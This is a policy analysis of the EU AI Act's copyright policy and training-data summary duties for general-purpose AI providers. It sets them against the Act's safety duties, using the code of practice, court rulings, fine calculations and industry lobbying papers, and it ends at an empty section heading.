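# Copyright and training-data disclosure duties as causes of industry resistance to AI safety rules

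## What do the AI Act and its code of practice ask of AI developers?

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and much of it follows the pattern of EU product-safety law. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Under the Act, a provider is a company or body that places such a model on the EU market. Every provider must document its model, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. The few providers with the most advanced models must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, to help providers comply.

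Some observers believe AI firms objected more to the copyright and disclosure duties in the AI Act and its code of practice than to the safety duties. They think separating the two sets of duties would keep firms in agreement with the safety rules.

When the final code appeared, Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, said that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures but that the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse. (An opt-out is a machine-readable notice with which an author or publisher refuses the use of a work for automated analysis.) De Champris also called the code as a whole too prescriptive, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. These comments suggest that copyright was the group's larger complaint, but they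 are not evidence that it would have welcomed the code without the copyright chapter.

### The duties and whom they bind

Article 53 places four duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which carries the text in force since 27 July 2026. First, a provider must write and update technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and on the results of its evaluation. It must give this on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. Second, it must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. Third, it must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, especially for finding and respecting opt-outs. EU law allows copying for text and data mining, a form of automated analysis, unless the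 rights holder has opted out. Fourth, it must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training.

The regulator must keep the information it receives confidential, including trade secrets. Only the training-data summary goes to the public, which helps explain why firms and authors have argued over it so much. In June 2024, Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* described the new law as prying open one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets.

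The Commission uses computing power as a rough test of who falls under the article. According to its *General FAQ* on the guidelines for providers, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that much compute. A firm that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then it has to document only its own changes. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the two documentation duties but must still provide the copyright policy and the summary.

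Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses such risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is not among the most capable. Under the legal text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, the provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

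The code has three chapters, and each duty but one has a chapter to go with it:

| Duty | Article | Where the method of compliance lies | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | 53(1)(a) | Code, Transparency chapter | All providers, except for open-source models without systemic risk |
| Information for firms that build on the model | 53(1)(b) | Code, Transparency chapter | All providers, except for open-source models without systemic risk |
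| Copyright policy | 53(1)(c) | Code, Copyright chapter | All providers |
| Public training-data summary | 53(1)(d) | The Commission's mandatory template, outside the code | All providers |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | 55(1)(a) to (d) | Code, Safety and Security chapter | Providers of models with systemic risk |

Only providers of models with systemic risk owe both the copyright duties and the safety duties. A small developer has no Article 55 safety duties to compare with its copyright duties, so its complaints about copyright are poor evidence of which duties firms resent more. That evidence has to come from the few companies at the frontier. The law also separates disclosure from safety less sharply than the claim does, since a model's technical documentation must include its evaluation results, and the information for other firms covers its limitations.

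### The training-data summary is not part of the code

A firm must publish a summary of its training data whether or not it signs the code of practice. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the template for that summary, use of the template is mandatory, while adherence to the code is voluntary and concerns other obligations, such as the copyright policy. The two are easy to confuse because Article 56 of the Act lists the summary's level of detail among the issues that codes of practice should cover. The Commission instead dealt with it in the separate template, published on 24 July 2025, two weeks after the code.

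A firm that refuses the whole code therefore still has to publish a summary of its training data on the Commission's form. If it doesn't, it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is the same for a firm that neglects its model's systemic risks. Dislike of the summary requirement may well have affected a firm's view of the Act, but it cannot explain a refusal to sign the code, because the firm must publish the summary either way.

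### What a signature gives a firm

Signing the code changes how a firm shows that it complies with Articles 53 and 55, but not its duties under them. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed that the code is an adequate means of showing compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, using it reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty. In its invitation to sign, the European Commission added that its enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they follow the code. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets fines. The AI Office promised that for the first year, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith.

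These are real advantages, but they fall short of immunity. Under Article 53(4), a firm is legally presumed to conform only if it follows a harmonised standard, a technical norm that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Firms that stay outside the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", explain why those means are adequate, and wait for the Commission's assessment. It is less certain how free firms are in practice to take this route. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, argues in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects a provider either to have signed or to comply with the code's three chapters in another way. If so, the Office measures even firms that rejected the code against it.

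Firms can also sign the chapters separately. Article 56 of the Act already allowed a provider without a systemic-risk model to limit itself to the Article 53 part. A week after the code came out, the Commission confirmed that any company may adopt some chapters and leave out others, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers told they can opt out*. A firm that leaves a chapter out loses the benefit of the code for that chapter only, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

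Copyright and safety duties are less tightly bundled than the claim implies. They fall under the same Act, regulator and ceiling on fines, but since July 2025 a frontier developer has been able to endorse the safety chapter of the code of practice and decline the copyright chapter. The code therefore already largely separates the two. Separating them further would require new legislation to remove the copyright duties from the Act.

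### How copyright entered a product-safety law

The Act's first annex lists EU laws on products such as machinery, toys, lifts, gas appliances and medical devices (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission had such products in mind when it proposed the Act in 2021. Euractiv's *MEPs close in on rules for general purpose AI, foundation models* (2023) noted that the proposal did not cover AI that could handle a wide variety of tasks. The proposal's 108 pages contained the word "chatbot" once. In February 2023 Dragos Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who led work on the bill, still said that the text would not deal with generative AI in depth.

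The Parliament changed course in 11 days that April. *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, by Coulter and Mukherjee for Reuters, reconstructs the episode from interviews with four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks. On 17 April the dozen MEPs drafting the bill signed an open letter urging world leaders to hold a summit on controlling the most advanced AI systems. The letter agreed with parts of an appeal from a Musk-backed organisation, which had warned of existential risk from AI. On the same day Tudorache and the other lead member, Brando Benifei, proposed that companies with generative AI systems disclose any copyrighted material they had trained on, and the proposal won cross-party support. The same lawmakers were therefore acting on fear of powerful AI and concern for authors at the same time.

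Lawmakers had reasons to want disclosure. Getty Images, the picture agency, was suing over the use of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, and critics were attacking OpenAI for refusing to describe its training data. OpenAI had published the exact composition of GPT-3's training data but nothing comparable for GPT-4. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) later pointed out this change in arguing for a detailed summary.

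Disclosure was also the mildest of the copyright proposals before the committee. Some members had first wanted to ban the use of copyrighted material for training, a source told Mukherjee and Foo (2023), in *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI*. Axel Voss, a conservative, proposed that companies ask copyright owners for permission before using their work, but colleagues rejected this as too restrictive and likely to hold back a young industry. Others inside and outside the Parliament called for a ban on ChatGPT, or for its classification as high-risk, a category that carries far heavier duties under the Act. Svenja Hahn, a liberal MEP, defended the compromise as friendly to innovation because it avoided that classification and instead set requirements on transparency and quality. Firms came to see the disclosure duty as a burden, but its supporters could at first present it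 as the moderate outcome.

The Parliament's wording of May 2023 required a public summary of "training data protected under copyright law", according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. On 9 May, Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* (2023) called on lawmakers to reconsider this provision and look instead at access to datasets, incentives to cooperate with rightsholders (authors, performers, publishers and others who own the rights) and standard forms of opt-out.

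The final Act added the copyright policy, with its duty to respect opt-outs. It also widened the summary from protected works to all training content, so the summary now serves more people than rightsholders. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists data protection, non-discrimination, scientific research and fair competition among the summary's other purposes, and bases the copyright purpose on the right to intellectual property in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Protecting fundamental rights is one of the Act's stated aims, alongside health and safety. A defender of the arrangement can fairly say that copyright fits this law better than its annex covering products such as toys and lifts suggests.

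### The timetable

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, which came out ten weeks late, on 10 July. The template followed on 24 July, nine days before the duties took effect on 2 August. For the next year the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules, and Mätzler recalls its supervision in that period as very cooperative.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it would normally start by requesting documents on compliance with Article 53 or 55. If the answers fell short, it would evaluate the model, then order the fault corrected, and in serious cases restrict the model's availability in the EU.

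Six days before that date, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, came into force. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers rushed it through to postpone the rules on high-risk AI systems before they took effect. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The amendments moved none of the dates for general-purpose models, and the Commission's text of Article 53 marks no passage as new or amended.

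Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. Until then, a missing training-data summary for one of these models is not a breach, and it is little evidence of whether the developer objects to publishing one. Summaries for these models may omit information that the provider can no longer recover, or could recover only with disproportionate effort, but the provider must justify the gap in the summary.

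## What do the copyright and training-data duties require, and what do they cost a developer?

The copyright policy and the training-data summary both build on the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Article 4 of that directive contains an exception for text and data mining, which applies only if the developer has lawful access to the works and the rightsholders have not opted out. Developers who train models in Europe rely on this exception, and the AI Act did not change it.

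### The Copyright chapter

The Copyright chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is six pages long and has five measures. It replaces the previous draft's "best efforts" wording with firm commitments, according to Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to write a single copyright policy document covering every general-purpose model it places on the EU market, keep it up to date and make specific staff responsible for it. The code encourages but does not require firms to publish a summary of the policy.

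Measure 1.2 covers web crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically. Signatories promise not to get around paywalls or other technical barriers, and to skip websites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. The EU is to publish links to the authorities' lists of such sites. In *Final AI Code of Practice published*, Culture Action Europe objected that this rule leaves out non-commercial piracy, and asked whether a pirate site missing from the lists would escape it.

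Under Measure 1.3, which covers opt-outs, a signatory's crawlers must read and obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Signatories must also respect other machine-readable signals, such as photo metadata, but only if a standards body has adopted the signal, or if it is technically mature, widely used and generally agreed in EU-led talks with rightsholders and developers. Signatories publish information about their crawlers and offer rightsholders automatic notice of changes. The code only encourages companies that also run a search engine to ensure that a site's opt-out from training does not harm its place in search results.

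Measure 1.4 requires signatories to install proportionate safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces training content, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms, whether they build the model into their own products or supply it to others. Measure 1.5 requires them to give rightsholders a contact point and a way to submit complaints electronically. Signatories must handle a complaint diligently and within a reasonable time only if it is precise and well substantiated, and they may disregard one that is manifestly unfounded or repeats an earlier one.

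A firm can follow all five measures and still infringe copyright. Under the chapter's recitals, following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law, which remains a matter for the courts. For example, a signatory whose own crawlers obey every robots.txt file may train on a dataset that someone else scraped despite opt-outs, and copyright law still applies to that data. Following the chapter therefore helps a firm much more with the AI Office than against a rightsholder in court.

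### The template for the public summary

The European Commission's template for the training-data summary has three sections. The first identifies the provider and the model and gives the size of the training data for each type of content, in very broad bands. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The second lists the sources of the data, and the third describes how the provider dealt with opt-outs and illegal content. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning.

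Suppose that a large company releases Tern-1, an invented model that handles text and images. A shortened version of its summary might look like this:

| Part of the template | Entry for Tern-1 |
|---|---|
| 1. General information | Text: more than 10 trillion tokens. Images: 1 million to 1 billion. Latest data: March 2026. Mostly English, with all official EU languages |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Named, with links: a web archive, a collection of source code, a collection of government records. Described without a name: books in several languages, many under copyright |
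| 2.2 Private datasets | Commercial licences from rightsholders: yes, for text and images. From other third parties: customer-service transcripts containing personal data |
| 2.3 Crawled data | Crawler: TernBot, which collects training text, obeys robots.txt and stays out of paywalled pages. Period: January 2024 to March 2026. News sites, forums, blogs and government portals. A file lists 200,000 domains |
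| 2.4 User data | Conversations with the company's chatbot: yes. Data from its other products: yes, a photo-sharing service |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Text from an earlier, unreleased model of the company's own, with a general description of what that model had trained on |
| 2.6 Other sources | Answers written by paid annotators |
| 3.1 Opt-outs | Signatory of the code: yes. The crawler checks robots.txt before each visit |
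| 3.2 Illegal content | Blocklists and classifiers remove child sexual abuse material and terrorist content |

The provider must name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning that it supplies more than 3% of the public-dataset material of one type. Suppose Tern-1 was trained on 4 trillion tokens of public text: 3.2 trillion from the web archive, 600 billion of source code, 170 billion of government records and about 30 billion from 200,000 books. The threshold is 120 billion tokens, so the company must name the first three datasets. It can describe the books in general terms, though authors would probably care most about them.

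For pages the company crawled itself, it must instead list the top 10% of domains, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. If TernBot collected from 2 million domains, the company must list 200,000. A small or medium-sized firm lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, so a start-up that ran the same crawl would list 1,000. Neither has to list the domains inside the web archive, because a third party compiled it and it counts as a public dataset.

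Licensed data requires the least detail. The company ticks a box to confirm that it has licences and states the type of content, but does not have to name the newspapers or picture agencies that licensed it. It must name other private datasets only if its use of them is already public. It does not have to disclose the proportions in which it mixed its sources. For synthetic data, it must name any model on the market whose output it trained on, which would expose training on a competitor's model.

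The provider must publish the summary on its website, and wherever else it distributes the model, by the day the model goes on sale in the EU. If further training on new data requires a change to the summary, the provider must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

### Staff time and trade secrets

The staff cost comes mainly from keeping records. To fill in the template, a company needs to know the size of each dataset after filtering, how much text it took from each domain, and what its crawlers did and when. A developer that logs this information as it goes can produce the summary fairly cheaply, but one that did not has to reconstruct it. Of the copyright measures, the output safeguards in Measure 1.4 probably cost the most, because engineers have to test and adjust them for each new model, whereas the policy document and the contact point are small jobs.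 These costs are not large for a company that spends heavily on training a frontier model, but they are a heavier burden on small developers, which is presumably why the chapter bases the effort it expects of a firm on the firm's size.

The loss of secrets is harder to judge. A rival that reads Tern-1's summary learns which sites the company crawled and which public datasets it used, but not how it filtered the data, how much weight it gave each source, or whom it paid. Many engineers would consider those the more valuable secrets. The Commission designed the template to keep them confidential, and says it asked for specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights. Still, a ranked list of 200,000 domains would give a competitor a useful start on building a similar collection.

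Disclosing how synthetic data was made can reveal a breach of contract. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, note that OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. They suggest that a duty to disclose how data was made may discourage companies from using output this way.

### Exposure to lawsuits

A rightsholder who sues over training has to show that the developer copied their work, but the developer holds the evidence. Kochetkov (2026) points out in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* that rightsholders cannot inspect a training corpus, so the published summary is their only routine source of information. When the Hungarian website operator Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended that the judges leave the questions about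 training unanswered, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on the company's articles. Angela Mills Wade, who heads the European Publishers Council, the lobby group that published *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026), replied that a lack of evidence does not prove that no use took place.

A dataset list can supply that missing evidence to thousands of people at once, because everyone whose work is in a named dataset can find out, and so can their lawyers. These people already have a legal right, and the copying they complain of has already happened.

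A safety report seldom produces a comparable group of claimants. If a company finds in testing that its model could give some help to a person trying to make a biological weapon, the finding concerns a risk to the public at large. The model has not yet injured anybody, and the test infringed nobody's rights. If someone is injured later, they could use the report in court, for instance to show that the company knew of a danger and did nothing. A copyright claim can start on the day the training-data summary appears.

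Shen and colleagues see the same incentive in California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a description of their training data. They argue that complying can raise the risk of a lawsuit, so a developer may rationally prefer the penalty for not disclosing to more serious liability under copyright or privacy law. They put the civil penalty at no more than $2,500 per violation.

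### The fine and the settlement

A copyright settlement can exceed even the EU's fines. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, but that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had no such defence for acquiring and keeping pirated copies. Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

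Under the AI Act's ceiling of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, a fine can reach $1.5 billion only at a turnover of $50 billion or more:

| Annual turnover | Highest fine | Compared with the $1.5 billion settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Below €500 million | €15 million | About 1% |
| $10 billion | $300 million | 20% |
| $50 billion | $1.5 billion | Equal |
| $300 billion | $9 billion | Six times as much |

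If a company with a turnover of $10 billion were certain to pay the maximum fine for publishing nothing, that would still be cheaper than publishing whenever publication raised the chance of a $1.5 billion claim by more than 20 percentage points. On the same assumptions, publishing nothing would never be cheaper for a company with a turnover of $300 billion. This suggests that specialised AI companies fear the disclosure duty more than the technology giants do, relative to the penalty for ignoring it. Firms might also resent the copyright and disclosure duties more than the safety duties, even though the ceiling on fines is the same, because private claims can add to the cost.

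This example should be treated with caution for several reasons. Disclosure does not itself create liability. Anthropic faced trouble because it had downloaded pirated books, and a developer that had bought or licensed its books would have had much less to fear from a list of them. The AI Act, as Shen and colleagues observe, gives individuals no explicit right to sue, so a rightsholder must still win under copyright law. The Commission can order a correction as well as a fine, so a company that refused to publish might pay the fine and have to publish anyway. The settlement was also American, and US law lets owners of registered works claim a set sum per work without proving any loss, while European courts generally award less. However, a summary published in Europe could still help American lawyers bring claims in the US.

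### What counts as an opt-out

A developer's legal risk from disclosing its sources depends on whether it copied them lawfully, and the law on this is unsettled. The first open question is what form an opt-out must take. Obeying robots.txt is easy because a crawler can read the file instantly, but many websites instead state in their terms of use, in ordinary prose, that nobody may use their content to train AI.

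German judges considered such terms when a photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets for AI training. LAION argued that a ban in the picture agency's website terms was not machine-readable. The court ruled for LAION on a different ground, the exception for scientific research. According to SAA, a European association for the collecting societies of screenwriters and directors, the judges added in a side remark that a ban in ordinary language might count, since state-of-the-art technology should be able to read it. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, draws a stricter test from the LAION litigation, under which a ban written in prose would be weak because software must be able to detect the opt-out and act on it without human interpretation.

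The Copyright chapter does not settle what form a rightsholder's opt-out must take. Signatories promise to obey robots.txt and agreed protocols, but rightsholders keep the right to opt out "in any appropriate manner". If courts accept opt-outs written in prose, a developer would have to run software that interprets the terms of each site it visits, and a crawl that had obeyed only robots.txt might turn out to have copied many works unlawfully. CMS's *AI Training vs Copyright* (2026) reported that the Commission consulted on machine-readable opt-outs until 23 January 2026, hoping that industry experience would help it define the state of the art.

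### Training outside the EU

Recital 106 of the AI Act calls for every provider that places a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese developers, to comply with the copyright-policy duty wherever it trained the model. The aim is to stop firms from gaining an advantage by training in countries with looser copyright rules. A recital explains the purpose of a law but does not create duties by itself.

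Copyright law, however, is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying takes place normally governs it. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (2024) argues that the recital goes beyond Article 53, the provision it is meant to explain, by extending the policy duty, and with it the opt-out, to copying abroad. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) quotes the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais as saying that the recital was supposed to create a level playing field but has brought more confusion than clarity.

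The cost of the regime depends partly on whether Recital 106 binds companies that train outside Europe. A company that trains in Europe already had to respect opt-outs before the AI Act, so the Act mostly adds paperwork and public disclosure. A company that trains in the United States may have a fair-use defence there for copying works whose owners have opted out. If Recital 106 binds that company, the Act takes away data it could otherwise have used, and losing that data could cost it more than the paperwork.

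### Two court cases

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled on another unsettled point, whether a trained model can itself contain an unlawful copy. GEMA, the German music-rights society, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, that memorisation in a model's parameters is a form of copying, and that the text-and-data-mining exception does not cover it. It also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the output. The decision came from a court of first instance and was open to appeal.

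If higher courts agree, a developer could infringe copyright just because its model memorised a work, even if nobody had opted out. GEMA did not need a list of datasets, because the chatbot's answers gave it the evidence. The training-data summary adds little to a plaintiff's case when a model can recite the work. It matters more for the far larger number of works that a model learned from but cannot repeat.

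Like Company, which runs Hungarian websites, sued Google in the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. One of its sites reported in 2023 that a singer named Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that Gemini, when asked to summarize the article, added a pool and its dimensions, which were not in the original. Like Company based its claim on the special right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles.

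Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, gave a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. The judges usually follow their advisers, but they had not ruled by 30 November, when the Finnish law firm Hannes Snellman published its commentary. *AI And Copyright* (2026) sets out the opinion's conclusions in some detail.

Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions on training, both because evidence was lacking and because, in Szpunar's view, training a model is not an "online use" of a press publication. On that reasoning, even a summary naming Like Company's site would not have saved this part of its claim. Szpunar nevertheless took the view that the text-and-data-mining exception in principle permits developers to train on protected works if they had lawful access and the rightsholders had not opted out, though courts may find exceptions in unusual cases. Szpunar (2026),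 in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, cautioned that some of the remarks on these hypothetical matters were provisional. If the Court declines to answer the questions on training, its judgment will neither change the Munich ruling nor settle the dispute over Recital 106.

Szpunar was less favourable to developers on chatbot answers. The opinion deals with systems that fetch an article when a user asks a question and base the answer on it. This can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot got around a paywall or another technical barrier, or if the answer keeps the article's form of expression so recognisable that the user no longer needs to read the original. Anyone may repeat the facts, but paraphrasing does not automatically avoid infringement. The provider is responsible if infringement is inherent in its business model or if it failed to install adequate safeguards. Szpunar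 thought that Google had probably not infringed in the case of the dolphin article, but left the facts to the Hungarian court.

Landauro and Foo (2026) reported in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* that Google welcomed the recognition that EU law allows training on publicly available information. The European Publishers Council thought Szpunar's reasoning supported opt-outs written in ordinary language.

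If the Court adopts the opinion, the legal risk from training will fall mainly on developers that ignored opt-outs or gained access unlawfully. A plaintiff would then benefit most from the summary's description of the crawler's behaviour, the dates of collection and the account of how the provider handled opt-outs. Much of the remaining risk would come from live retrieval of articles, which the AI Act's copyright duties hardly address. The template's mandatory sections leave out material that a model only consults while answering, and the safeguards in Measure 1.4 concern the reproduction of training content.

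### Does the summary achieve its purpose?

Defenders of the summary can reply that the Commission has already made large concessions to developers. It took comments from 111 stakeholders, including developers and rightsholders, and settled on size bands so wide that they reveal almost nothing about the mix of data. Licensors stay anonymous. The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used a particular work. For domains outside the published list, the Commission only recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a site. On this view, the form burdens developers too little to justify much resistance.

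It is also unclear how much the form helps rightsholders. Shen and colleagues compared the stated goals of data-transparency laws with the information each goal requires. They concluded that a general description of the data is too vague for copyright, and that a creator needs what they call membership access, a yes-or-no answer on whether a given work is in the training data. The EU's list of domains provides something like this for the biggest sources and nothing for the rest. A newspaper that finds its domain in Tern-1's file knows that the company used its pages, but one that doesn't can't tell whether its pages were used, because the company may have used less of its text than of others', or taken it from the web archive.

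Their second concern is enforcement, and they use American food labels as a warning. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet it later stopped random sampling. From 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. The EU is better placed, since it has a standard form, a single regulator and large fines. But it is very difficult to tell from a model's behaviour what its developer left out of a summary, so the AI Office would need access to the training data to be sure.

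Their third concern is that even accurate disclosure may change little. If the law allows a developer to train on a work, telling the author about it gives the author no remedy. Under Szpunar's reading of the exception, most rightsholders who had not opted out would be in that position. Kochetkov coded 40 laws, court decisions and policy documents from the EU, the US and elsewhere, and found none that created a general duty to acknowledge the authors whose works a developer used for training.

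The summary is probably most useful to large publishers and platforms, because their sites are the most likely to appear in the top 10% and they have the lawyers to act on what they find. They can also use the information to negotiate. The European Publishers Council wants voluntary licensing deals and argues that publishers need a meaningful basis for bargaining. For a developer, the most likely consequence of an accurate summary may therefore be a request for payment from a large publisher, followed by a lawsuit if the talks fail.

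## What did firms ask to change while the code was being drafted?

Firms had about ten months to influence the code. The AI Office opened the process in September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people. The chairs, independent experts who wrote the text, published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025. All participants could comment on each draft in writing. Developers of general-purpose models, the only companies the code was meant to bind, also had their own workshops with the chairs.

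Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its German partner LobbyControl criticised the arrangement in *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published in April 2025. Civil society groups got one workshop, after the third draft, where they were told that only minor changes were still possible. The AI Act offers some justification for the arrangement, since it invites developers to take part in drawing up a code and other groups to support the work.

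The investigation also contains the most direct testimony that firms cared most about copyright. An anonymous employee of an AI governance non-profit said that industry's pushback on external evaluation and risk mitigation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". BusinessEurope, a federation of European employers, told the Swedish government that copyright was the "make or break" chapter.

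The anonymous witness followed the drafting closely and had no obvious reason to play down the fight over safety. But non-profits could not attend the developers' workshops, and sources told the investigators that nobody circulated the minutes. The witness therefore knew more about what firms argued in front of other participants than about what they asked for in private. Some of the private requests are now public, in papers on the drafts that Google and Microsoft sent to German ministries.

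### The papers in the German lobby register

Germany's parliament keeps a public register, the Lobbyregister, in which lobbyists file their position papers. Google Germany GmbH's entry, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), includes the two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which Google sent to the finance ministry on 17 February 2025.

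Microsoft sent the economy ministry *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* on 10 February 2025 and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* on 8 April, according to Microsoft Deutschland GmbH's Lobbyregister entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025).

The two February papers are about the second draft of the code, and Microsoft's April paper is about the third. The table counts each main bullet point as one request, even if it includes several changes. For the April paper, the table uses the list of key recommendations at the start.

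| Subject of the request | Google, February 2025 | Microsoft, February 2025 | Microsoft, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Documentation and training data | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety duties for models with systemic risk | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Both disclosure and safety | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 8 |

Microsoft's requests were mostly about safety duties. Its two lists have the same totals, but some of the requests differ. By April it had stopped asking for changes to a rule fixing the share of engineering hours a firm must spend on safety work, detailed security requirements for stored models, and six-monthly reports. It replaced these with requests about other parts of the safety text, such as the qualifications of staff who test models. It repeated its objections to mandatory external evaluation and to duties that extended beyond the model to the products built on it.

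Most of Google's requests were about copyright and disclosure. Two are hard to classify. One is about public reporting, including reports every six months, and the other is about "key performance indicators", the measures that the second draft attached to each commitment. Even if both count as safety requests, Google made four requests about copyright and disclosure and three about safety.

### What the count can and cannot show

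The count shows that both companies contested the safety duties, Microsoft at length, while the copyright dispute was at its height. They would probably still have objected to the second draft if the drafters had removed its copyright section.

The count does not show how strongly a firm felt about each request. A company that would refuse to sign the code because of one copyright measure, but would only prefer six changes to the safety text, would produce the same list as Microsoft. The safety text was also far longer, so it gave firms more to object to. Sixteen of the third draft's 18 commitments applied only to models with systemic risk. The European Parliament's research service counted 40 measures in the final code, five of them on copyright (EPRS, 2025). That is one in eight, the same share as in each of Microsoft's lists. A firm that objected to all parts of the draft at the same rate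 would produce a similar list.

The choice of reader matters too, because Microsoft wrote to the economy ministry, while the justice ministry is responsible for copyright in Germany. Microsoft could also raise copyright more directly with Alexander Peukert, a Frankfurt law professor who co-chaired the work on the copyright rules. According to the University of Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*, he discussed the second draft with Microsoft on 7 February, three days before the company sent its paper to Berlin.

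The companies' papers are also not fully independent of each other. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of mandatory risks to the optional ones. The same request from two companies may therefore reflect one joint decision.

The detail in a firm's requests indicates its priorities better than their number does, though still imperfectly. Under the heading "Scope Creep", Google complained about copyright and about mandatory third-party risk assessments, and wrote more about the risk assessments. But its specific proposals there all concerned copyright. It asked for a "reasonable efforts" standard for opt-outs and for checking datasets, and for the copyright measures not to apply outside the EU. On risk assessments, it asked in that recommendation only that the code respect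 the limits of the Act. This suggests that Google had thought harder about what it wanted on copyright.

Microsoft's April paper, by contrast, gives more space to the safety duties than to copyright. After its opening list of key recommendations, it uses nine passages to explain each of its complaints about the safety duties and suggest amendments. Three more passages cover the documentation form. Copyright gets one sentence in the opening list and no explanation.

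### External evaluation

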